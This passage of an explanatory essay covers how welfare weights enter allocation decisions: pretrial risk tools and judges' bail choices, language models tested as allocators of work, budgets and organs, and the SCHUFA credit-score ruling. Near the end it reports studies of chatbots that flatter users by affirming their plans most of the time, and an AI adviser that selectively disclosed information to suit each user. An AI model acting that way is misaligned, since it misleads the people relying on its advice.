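Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers. Of the 2,387 people in the language-model data, some did worse than under random choice when the system maximised total welfare without floors. The same was true of the standard way of training language models on people's ratings, which the researchers show is roughly equivalent to asking one randomly chosen rater each time. Floors removed these losses, but average welfare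 fell further as the floors rose. Most of this fall was due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted strongly with everybody else's.

These results come from calculations on recorded choices, not trials of a working system, and they depend on the assumption that a fixed list of features captures what people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't cover anything missing from the list, so floors do not solve the problem of incomplete objectives. They also acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors gains power, but they do not say who should set them.

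The floors apply to each person's average over many decisions, so they may not protect someone in a single decision. In the version of the clinic table where plan B gives the worst-off group 15 life-years, a floor of 15 for that group selects B. A system allowed to choose at random can meet the same floor with a higher average total. If it picks C one time in six and A otherwise, the group still averages 15 life-years and the average total rises from 90 to 95. This is a sensible way to meet the floor for software that makes thousands of small decisions about the same people. If there is only one clinic to build, however, the group has a five in six chance of getting 10 life-years, which is below the floor.

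## Bail decisions, with a risk estimate reported to the judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Software called a *pretrial risk tool* estimates the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge weighs that risk against the defendant's liberty, often within a few minutes. The tool has a narrower job than machine planners such as the AI Economist, which combine everyone's interests into one score.

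Many judges set *cash bail*, a sum the defendant must put up to get out of jail, instead of releasing defendants outright or ordering them held. Defendants who cannot raise the money stay in jail, though no court has convicted them.

### How a score reaches the judge

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Scientists built it with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The developers worked out how strongly each fact predicted trouble in 750,000 past cases (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). They then seem to have rounded the results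 to whole numbers, so that an official can add up points to get a score.

The points become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violent offences. The scoring is the same everywhere. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that in each place, local judges, prosecutors and public defenders agree on a chart that turns each combination of scores into a recommendation. The chart usually reflects local policy goals, the law and the money available for supervision. The judge receives the scores, the nine facts and the recommendation, and may ignore them all.

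The PSA is therefore a reporting system that also makes a recommendation. Its developers published the weights that turn criminal history into a prediction. The local chart adds a different kind of weight by setting how much risk justifies restricting someone's freedom. The judge can then apply a third set without stating it.

The predictions are better than chance but far from certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review the research in *Man and Machine*, cite an analysis of six pretrial tools in which a standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A value of 0.64 means that if a released defendant who got into trouble is paired at random with one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

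### Can a report leave the weighing out?

A reporting system is supposed to keep prediction separate from weighing. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists cannot do this. They have to accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never fully proves, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

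The same applies to calling a defendant dangerous. Suppose that jailing someone who would have caused no trouble is $k$ times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit an offence, and that the chance of an offence is $p$. Jail is the better choice when $p>k(1-p)$, or

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If needless jailing and mistaken release are equally bad, the risk threshold for jailing is 50 per cent. If needless jailing is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and if it is a quarter as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. An expert who calls a defendant with a 30 per cent risk "too dangerous to release" has assumed that $k$, the badness of needless jailing relative to mistaken release, is below about 0.43.

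Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the value judgements to whoever acts on it. He added that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, in which the same mistake does different amounts of harm, so a scientist could not know which mistake to guard against. For example, a 30 per cent chance of missing court may be ample reason to text a defendant the day before but far too little to justify jail.

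Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence means accepting a hypothesis about it. The dispute has limited bearing on bail, because Jeffrey's kind of report leaves more of the weighing to the judge, who can apply any value of $k$ to "30 per cent" but not to "dangerous" alone.

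A better rejoinder is that people make value judgements before there is any probability to report. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that they often do so when they choose which outcome to predict. Courts worry about flight and danger, but the tools predict missed court dates and new arrests. Someone who misses the bus to court counts the same as someone who leaves the country. Arrests also depend on how many officers patrol a neighbourhood, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

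The next choice, how to divide the scores into categories, affects what the judge learns. In Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, court staff scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist and then telephoned a judge. They described the risk as "low" (0 to 5 points), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 or more), without giving the score. The judge therefore heard the same label for a defendant with 13 points as for one with 6, but a higher-risk label for one with 14. The labels also came without probabilities, so a judge could not tell whether "moderate" meant a risk of 10 per cent or 40.

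Albright compared defendants just above and just below the line between low and moderate risk. These defendants differed very little except in their label, so a jump in judges' decisions at the line reflects the label's effect. By comparing the jump before and after a law required judges to consider the labels, Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80 per cent of cases.

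The same law, which took effect in June 2011, recommended release without money bail for everyone below "high". About 90 per cent of defendants fell below that cut-off, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the recommendation would have had to cover only defendants scoring below 4 points, instead of everyone below 14. The predictions don't favour either cut-off, and Albright calls the choice normative. The legislature made that choice in a public statute, so voters knew who was responsible. An analyst who picks the cut-off for "high" while building a tool makes a similar choice with much less scrutiny.

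So the labels fail Jeffrey's test, but a percentage would pass only part of it, because a report can also mislead by what it leaves out. Pretrial tools predict what will happen if the judge releases the defendant. They do not predict what will happen if the judge sets bail, which is the other half of the decision. Take two defendants with these invented risks of a new arrest:

| | Without cash bail | With cash bail |
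|---|---|---|
| Defendant A | 30% | 10% |
| Defendant B | 30% | 30% |

A and B have the same ordinary risk score. If imposing bail is a tenth as bad as a new arrest, bail makes sense for A, since it cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, but it harms B with no benefit. Imai and colleagues propose *triage scores*, which would use both columns. They also allow for a "backlash" group, whom bail makes more likely to offend. That could happen if someone lost a job because of a few weeks in jail. In their framework, a judge who relies on the first column alone in effect gives no weight to a crime committed after bail.

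Tools also tend not to report how unreliable their predictions are. In *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) propose that every prediction should come with an error rate, and that the software should leave the case to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. They hope that judges who see how often the tool wrongly predicts trouble will be more hesitant to follow a recommendation to detain. The proposal is sensible, though someone would have to set the threshold for uncertainty.

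### How well judges weigh

Even a perfect report would be of limited use to a judge who weighed it badly. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared New York City's judges with an algorithm. The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. However, New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges might have behaved.

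Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results. By jailing the defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, courts could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from all levels of risk, rather than being the next riskiest. Judges in general also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as high-risk.

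On these two goals, the judges' decisions resemble plan D in the clinic example, because another option was better on both. The algorithm cannot determine whether the city should use the gain to reduce crime or to jail fewer people, which is still a choice between points on the Pareto front.

The comparison also assumes that judges have no other goals. A judge may predict correctly that a defendant is fairly risky but release her because she has a small child who depends on her. New York suited the study because the law there let judges consider only a narrow set of risks, and the gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges who cared about defendants' jobs or marriages. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted and found that at least 20 per cent of them still made systematic mistakes in prediction. Letting the algorithm make only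 the decisions where such mistakes occurred was an improvement, but whether it should make every decision depended on how one valued the results.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated judges' skill from their values. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but often overrode them. A judge who cares more about public safety will release fewer people, which is not in itself a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. If the defendants released by the judge committed misconduct more often, the judge was worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

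By this test, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Trouble before trial was 2.4 percentage points more common on average, an increase of 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have. In a survey, they said they paid attention to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

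These results are strong evidence against leaving overrides entirely to individual judgement. They don't support abolishing overrides, because that would also get rid of the best decisions. The skilled judges were hard to pick out in advance because their politics and experience were similar to those of the other judges, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

Consistency is separate from accuracy. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a short flowchart that would reproduce the decisions from the court's records. After excluding cases that no good flowchart could explain, they found that the charts matched 75 to 100 per cent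 of each magistrate's remaining decisions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a chart that always predicted refusal would also have done well.

The differences between magistrates are more troubling. When the researchers matched similar cases, a single magistrate decided the same way 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. By one estimate, two magistrates would disagree on 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or under. Two magistrates who each granted personal bonds at random in 17.5 per cent of cases would agree 71 per cent of the time, so the 55 per cent figure probably depends on which cases the researchers matched. Still, the gap between 76 and 55 per cent suggests that many defendants' freedom depended on which magistrate was on duty.

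Magistrates with different values of $k$ would produce such a gap even if all of them predicted perfectly. Nobody had asked the magistrates to state their weights, so a defendant could not learn that another magistrate in the same courthouse would have weighed youth quite differently.

### What happened when judges saw a score

Studies of past decisions cannot show whether a risk report improves judges' decisions, but two randomised trials of the PSA come closer to doing so. In each trial, judges saw the report for about half the cases, selected effectively at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from Dane County, Wisconsin, and Imai and colleagues report results from four counties in Utah. The table combines their figures.

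| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released without cash bail, no report | 75% | 18% |
| Judges released without cash bail, with report | 74% | 24% |

The recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but the judges were more lenient in Dane County. Following every recommendation would have made decisions harsher there and far more lenient in Utah. A fixed rule can therefore increase or reduce jailing, depending on how lenient judges were before.

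In Dane County, the report changed little. The judge's agreement with it rose from 70 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of defendants who got cash bail stayed at about a quarter. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and releasing someone who then got into trouble. The report did not significantly reduce either. Always following the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, and so would always following Llama 3, an early language model that the researchers gave the same facts.

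The New York findings came from a different kind of algorithm, which may explain why they seem to contradict these. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs from detailed local records and used it to rank defendants, whereas the PSA adds up a few whole numbers and the local chart then sets the threshold. A badly placed threshold can make decisions worse even when the ranking is good.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated how the comparison between the judge and the PSA alone depends on the weight given to needless bail. For violent offences, the judge did better than the PSA alone if one needless bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as one wrongful release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds, the data did not show which was better. Readers can compare these numbers with the weight they themselves give to liberty, as a report of consequences should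 allow.

In Utah the report raised releases by more than five percentage points, an increase of nearly a third. Earlier research had found smaller effects, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from work up to 2025 that risk tools have changed decisions modestly at most. Utah's procedure may explain the larger effect. Judges there made the first decision from a file, without a hearing, so nobody argued for or against release. The file held the charges, a police officer's short account of the arrest and whatever criminal history the judge looked up. The PSA's summary may therefore have added more information there than in a Wisconsin courtroom.

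Whether Utah's judges decided better with the report depends on how much weight one gives to each possible harm. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the report under a wide range of weights. Judges who saw the report imposed less cash bail, so their decisions look better the more harm one attributes to it. Under other weights the result is ambiguous. The researchers leave the choice of weights to the officials who would use such a tool.

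Kentucky's 2011 law allows a different test because it added a recommendation to risk labels that judges could already hear. Albright used records of about 131,000 cases to compare defendants on either side of the cutoff for "high" risk, before and after the law. For defendants just below the cutoff, the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent.

The recommendation had this effect even where it could have given judges almost no new information. Such releases rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and any judge could already see that these defendants were low-risk. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature's advice if a released defendant committed a crime. This explanation fits the data well, though the study did not measure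 judges' fear of blame directly.

In Bovens's terms, the recommendation moved part of the accountability from the judge to the legislature. That may be an improvement, since an elected body is suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear. But a recommendation can also have the opposite effect. When a tool recommends detention, releasing the defendant becomes a personal risk for the judge, and a cautious judge may jail people they privately think are harmless.

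### When a score changes what people care about

Fear of blame is one way a report can influence how people weigh consequences. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) found another in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They asked 2,140 members of the public to decide on pretrial release or on government home-improvement loans, with or without an algorithm's risk estimate. They tested whether seeing the estimate would only improve people's predictions or would also change how much weight they gave to risk in their decisions.

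Seeing the risk estimate changed how much weight participants gave to risk. In the bail cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, they became more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. These changes worked against the benefit of better predictions.

Suppose an official lends to anyone with less than a 40 per cent chance of default. A better estimate helps the official tell which applicants fall below that cutoff. But if seeing a percentage makes the official nervous and the cutoff drops to 30 per cent, an applicant at 35 per cent loses the loan, although nobody decided to make the policy stricter. Reporting the estimate would itself have changed how much weight the official gives to the risk of default.

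The participants were not judges, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail or deny anyone a loan. Professionals who make such decisions daily may have firmer habits. In Dane County the judge's use of cash bail hardly changed, and in Utah the judges became more lenient. Neither trial therefore shows the general increase in caution that Green and Chen found for loans. But a judge could become stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others without changing the overall use of bail. Courts could check for this by comparing how steeply the use of bail rises with risk when judges see a score and when they do not.

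The likely cause is that the report estimates the danger of release but not what jail does to a defendant's job, home or children. The risk estimate is easy to remember and to defend later. If the report also gave the expected days in jail and the share of similar defendants who cannot pay the bail, the judge could weigh those figures against the risk. Researchers would need to test such a report before courts relied on it, because it too might change how much weight judges give to each consequence.

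### What a formula would have to settle

Judges differ greatly, so a published formula that treats like cases alike is appealing. The New York results suggest that courts could also jail fewer people without more crime.

But a liver programme's formula only has to rank patients, because the number of livers is fixed. Bail, as Albright points out, is not in fixed supply, so a bail formula must also settle how many people to jail. That means fixing $k$, the weight given to a person's liberty, in advance for every defendant.

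A legislature could do that, and Kentucky's came close, but American law mostly leaves the decision to a judge who considers the individual. In Dane County, the law requires the judge to consider community ties as well as risk, and the PSA does not measure those ties. In federal courts, the Bail Reform Act of 1984 requires a judge who orders detention to give written reasons, and the defendant can ask for a review. A judge who wrote only "Your score was 14" would tell the defendant which rule applied but would not explain why this person must be jailed until trial.

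Keeping a person in charge also helps in practice, because the data can be wrong or incomplete. In Harris County, between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's decisions fitted no reasonable flowchart. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of these decisions and found an explanation for every one: a mistake in the data, a charge in another county, or a case detail that the database did not record. A formula using the same database would have missed all of this. They conclude that people must be able to correct the software when its information is wrong. Judges in all these studies departed from their risk tools often enough to show that they were still making the decision, which is not always true of lenders who rely on a credit score.

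The case for leaving bail to judges therefore depends heavily on the reasons they give. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but saying "flight risk" over the telephone was enough, which left a reviewing court almost nothing to examine. A useful reason would identify a fact the score didn't account for and explain why it outweighed the prediction. A judge who jails a low-scoring defendant for threatening a witness can say so in one sentence, and the defendant's lawyer can then dispute whether the threats happened.

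Written reasons in single cases would still not reveal that one magistrate is much harsher on young defendants than another. Courts could find such differences by using the software to analyse judges' decisions. The flowcharts from Harris County are, in effect, estimates of each magistrate's unstated weights, and a chief judge could ask two colleagues with very different charts to justify the difference. The comparison should include results as well as decisions, as Angelova and colleagues did by holding release rates equal. Otherwise the court might press its most skilled judges to decide cases as their colleagues do.

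## Language models that allocate scarce resources

Researchers could estimate the Harris County magistrates' weights from their decisions, even though the magistrates never stated them. The same approach works for a language model. Developers train a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude on large amounts of text and then adjust how it answers, without writing a welfare function into it. If an official asks it to divide a budget, the figures it gives will still imply weights, though nobody chose them.

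### A language model as mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 language models allocate paid work. Each model played the mayor of a small town whose 12 workers were smaller language models of very unequal ability. The mayor saw the workers' scores on standard tests and then handed out 50 questions one at a time. A worker earned a commission for every question it received, even if its answer was wrong, so the questions were the scarce resource. The researchers ran 63 such sets of questions, grouped so that the same workers tended to do best throughout a set.

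They scored each mayor on two things. Return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the computing. Equality comes from the Gini coefficient, which the AI Economist also used:

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of tasks worker $i$ received, $n$ the number of workers and $\bar x$ the average number of tasks per worker. Suppose four workers receive 7, 1, 1 and 1 tasks. The first differs from each of the other three by 6, and the sum counts every pair twice, so the numerator is $2\times3\times6=36$. The denominator is $2\times16\times2.5=80$, so the Gini coefficient is 0.45. Shi and colleagues call one minus this coefficient "fairness", here 0.55, and multiply it by return to get the overall score. With 12 workers, fairness is 0.5 if six of them share all the work equally and the other six get none.

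| Mayor | Score | Fairness | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (1st of 20) | 30.1 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 (3rd) | 28.5 | 0.64 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 28.0 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 24.2 | 0.53 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 High (20th) | 18.0 | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 36.5 | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Rule: one of those with the best return so far | 31.2 | 0.25 | 122.2 |
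| Random choice | 27.6 | 0.82 | 33.8 |

Twelve of the models scored below 0.5 on fairness, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most prioritised efficiency, which led to severe inequality. General ability was a poor predictor of a model's rank. Claude Opus 4.1 was first on Arena, a well-known ranking of chatbots, but 13th in this ranking, and GPT-5 High was joint second on Arena but last in this one.

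The models' allocations were unequal and also not very efficient. None had a return above 70, while the simple rule that favoured the best performers reached 122. The top five models form the Pareto front of the 20, and each of the other 15 did worse on both equality and efficiency than at least one of those five. A likely reason is that the weaker models relied too much on the test scores they saw at the start, since a strong preference for efficiency cannot explain doing worse on both goals. GPT-5 High's allocation followed those scores much more closely than DeepSeek-V3's did, and Grok 4's followed them closely but bore little relation to the workers' actual returns. The ranking therefore seems to depend more on how well the models judged the workers than on how they weighed equality against output.

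The researchers told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and reported the return and the Gini coefficient after each round, but they did not specify how to balance the two. They scored the results by multiplying return by fairness, so a 10 per cent gain in either counts equally. Hunyuan-TurboS would have won on return alone, and Kimi K2 on fairness alone. Two of the simple rules outscored every language model, so a town that shared the researchers' objective would do better to use one of those rules.

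Shi and colleagues added either a promised reward for equal allocations or a threatened penalty for unequal ones to the instructions of ten models. Each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered return by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to principle had less than half the effect. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.48 to 0.70, a larger change than the gap between the first and last models in the ranking.

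The researchers also limited how much the models could write before choosing, and report that models became more utilitarian when they reasoned less. Their detailed figures only partly support this. When they limited nine models to a one-sentence explanation, eight allocated work less equally, but return rose in only five.

### Other tasks, other weights

Studies published in 2026 gave models other things to allocate and appeared to find the opposite preference from the mayor experiment. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 medical cases, each with two defensible options. Every model favoured the options classed as justice, choosing them 57 to 70 per cent of the time. Within that class, the models leaned towards equal distribution rather than priority for the greatest need. But "equal distribution" here largely meant asking whether a treatment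 costing, say, $2 million a year takes too much of a limited budget. Someone maximising total health would ask the same question, so the results conflict less with the mayor experiment than the labels suggest.

Models and people differ more clearly over whether a patient's past behaviour should affect who gets an organ. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of drinking, smoking or drug use. Models and people held that patient equally responsible for the behaviour. But 67.6 per cent of people in an earlier study gave the kidney to the other patient, while models set to reason at length did so in 9.4 per cent of answers and the remaining models in 24.7 per cent. Most models picked at random nearly every time, and they rated allocation by past behaviour as unfair.

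The models are not obviously wrong. The British liver score also leaves out drinking, and any scheme that ignores past behaviour would have to draw lots between two otherwise identical patients. The danger, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, is that a doctor whose views on responsibility match the model's answers will also expect to agree with its choice of who gets the kidney.

Agreement was also modest on a less emotional question. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the questions that 150 people had answered about dividing a pirates' treasure, such as whether their own share was acceptable. The models matched an individual's answer 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and the most advanced ones did no better than small ones. People disagree with one another about these cases, so even a model that always predicted the majority answer would often be wrong about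 an individual. But the models also differed systematically from people in almost never accepting a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, which people sometimes did.

The choice of model can matter a great deal when budgets are large. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four models divide Spain's $390 billion social budget. On average, the models gave pensions 15 per cent, compared with a real share of 40 to 45 per cent, and gave housing about four times its real share. These gaps are probably exaggerated, because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the real shares appear to leave out. This problem does not affect comparisons between the models. Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions 25.6 per cent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent, so a ministry that switched from one to the other would change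 pension spending by about $69 billion.

No single welfare function fits all these results. The form of the question also matters. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that some models behave very differently when they choose from a menu of allocations than when they write their own. It is therefore safer to describe the welfare weights a model applies to one kind of question than to attribute general values to it.

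### Estimating the weights from choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, offer a way to estimate such weights for medical advice. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two defensible options each. For each of four values (the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice), an option gets +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. If $\Delta_v$ is the first option's mark on value $v$ minus the second's, and $p$ is the chance that the model picks the first option, the method finds the weights $w_v$ that best fit

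$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_v w_v\Delta_v.$$

Suppose the first option respects a patient's wishes at the expense of their health, and the second does the reverse. The differences are 2 for wishes and −2 for benefit. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the right-hand side is $2-1=1$, and the model picks the first option 73 per cent of the time.

Eight of the 12 models had weights within the range found among 25 American doctors. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, put 6 to 13 per cent of their total weight on the patient's wishes, compared with 44 per cent for the doctors as a group. These estimates are rough. When other doctors marked the options again, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two models, though the models furthest from the doctors mostly remained the furthest.

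The models' consistency is a firmer finding, and perhaps a more worrying one. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors chose the same option, but a typical model gave the same answer almost every time. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion, but if a health service installs one model everywhere, that opinion may come from the same model.

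### When the model only advises

An authority could keep the choice for itself and ask the model only to list the consequences of each option. The model still has to select, order and word them, so its report is no more value-free than a risk label given to a judge. In the clinic example, "Plan A adds the most life-years" and "Plan A gives the worst-off group a third of what plan B would" are both true, but a board that reads only the first may well vote differently from one that reads only the second.

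*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models slant their summaries of product reviews and news interviews. About 22 per cent of summaries changed the tone of the original, for instance from neutral to negative, and about 6 per cent gave noticeably more weight to the opening of the text. The four models were small or old, and the study did not test whether the wording changed anyone's decision. One remedy that worked well was to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately and give each the same space. A public authority could similarly require the model to fill in a fixed table that lists every consequence for every option.

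Experiments on decisions have mixed results. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people discussed political questions with a chatbot that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, without knowing which. Their opinions and their division of a public budget moved towards the chatbot's slant, whichever party they had favoured. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán add that people who knew more about AI were also influenced, but less.

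Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no such effect with an ordinary chatbot. They asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. The average was £25.80 among people who first discussed it with GPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another person and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. These differences were small enough to be chance, although people rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

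The chatbot may have changed little because it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the user's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it named a sum in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.

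That gap limits what we can learn from studies that question models in isolation. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o's choices between hypothetical outcomes to calculate that the model valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. The result is troubling, but it doesn't show what the same model would recommend to an aid agency after an hour of discussion with its staff.

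*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that an AI adviser disclosed information selectively to suit the user, though users' choices still became more alike overall. Two members of the clinic board who each consult a chatbot could therefore receive different facts about the same plans. The board would do better to request one report, before anyone tells the model which plan they prefer, and share it with every member.

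### Weights that nobody approved

Developers do publish guidance on values. Under Anthropic's constitution, as quoted by Chandak and colleagues, its Claude models should weigh "people's autonomy and right to self-determination", "individual wellbeing" and "equal and fair treatment of all individuals", among other things. The list does not specify how much each should count. A developer could fairly reply that the right balance depends on the case, and that the principles of medical ethics are also unranked. But nobody can tell from such a list whether a model that gives little weight to patients' wishes is behaving as its developer intended.

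The usual questions about weights therefore have unsatisfactory answers. The weights come out of training, and no official or legislature approved them. The public learns about them, if at all, from researchers who estimate them afterwards, and the estimates go out of date. The mayor experiment included DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 and its successor V3.1, released that August. In the main results, fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.53 between the two, while return rose from 54 to 59. Chandak and colleagues describe their results as "version-specific observations". If a supplier updates the model, an agency's policy could change without anyone in the agency knowing.

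A language model can write a fluent justification for an allocation decision, but it cannot be an actor in Bovens's sense because it faces no consequences. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that describing such systems as agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them. For a public decision, the authority that deployed the model is the obvious body to hold responsible. It could test the model on the kinds of cases it handles, publish the results, and repeat the tests before accepting any update.

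It could also let people rerun their own cases with one fact changed, as Sarah Meredith did with the liver calculator. The results would be informative but noisy. Chandak and colleagues found that rewording a case changed fewer than 9 per cent of three models' choices on average, while reversing its ethical content changed 23 per cent. An applicant whose result changed would need to repeat the test several times, using the version of the model that made the original decision.

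An authority that has already settled its priorities has a simpler option. The clinic board could set $w=0.6$ itself, use a language model to extract the predicted life-years from four long planning documents, and choose the plan by ordinary arithmetic. A new version of the model might extract different figures, which staff could check against the documents, but it could not change the weight given to the worst-off group.

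## The European ruling on credit scores and who counts as the decider

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a woman who had been refused a loan challenged SCHUFA, the private German credit agency that had scored her. SCHUFA argued that its customers, the lenders, make the decisions. The ruling means that the supplier of a reporting system can't always escape the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to somebody else.

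### A score with secret weights

SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of a group of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the woman, known as OQ, asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

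OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU to interpret the law. The CJEU answered more than five years after her complaint.

As with bail, one set of weights produces the prediction and another sets the cut-off, but here the agency chooses the first and the lender chooses the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns €500 when a customer repays and loses €5,000 when one defaults. The bank then expects to profit only if the chance of repayment is above 5,000/5,500, or about 91 per cent, so it turns down an applicant to whom the agency gives a 90 per cent chance of repaying. To understand the refusal, the applicant needs to know how the agency reached 90 per cent and why the bank requires 91.

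### Article 22 and the court's reasoning

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the CJEU had never interpreted the article before OQ's case.

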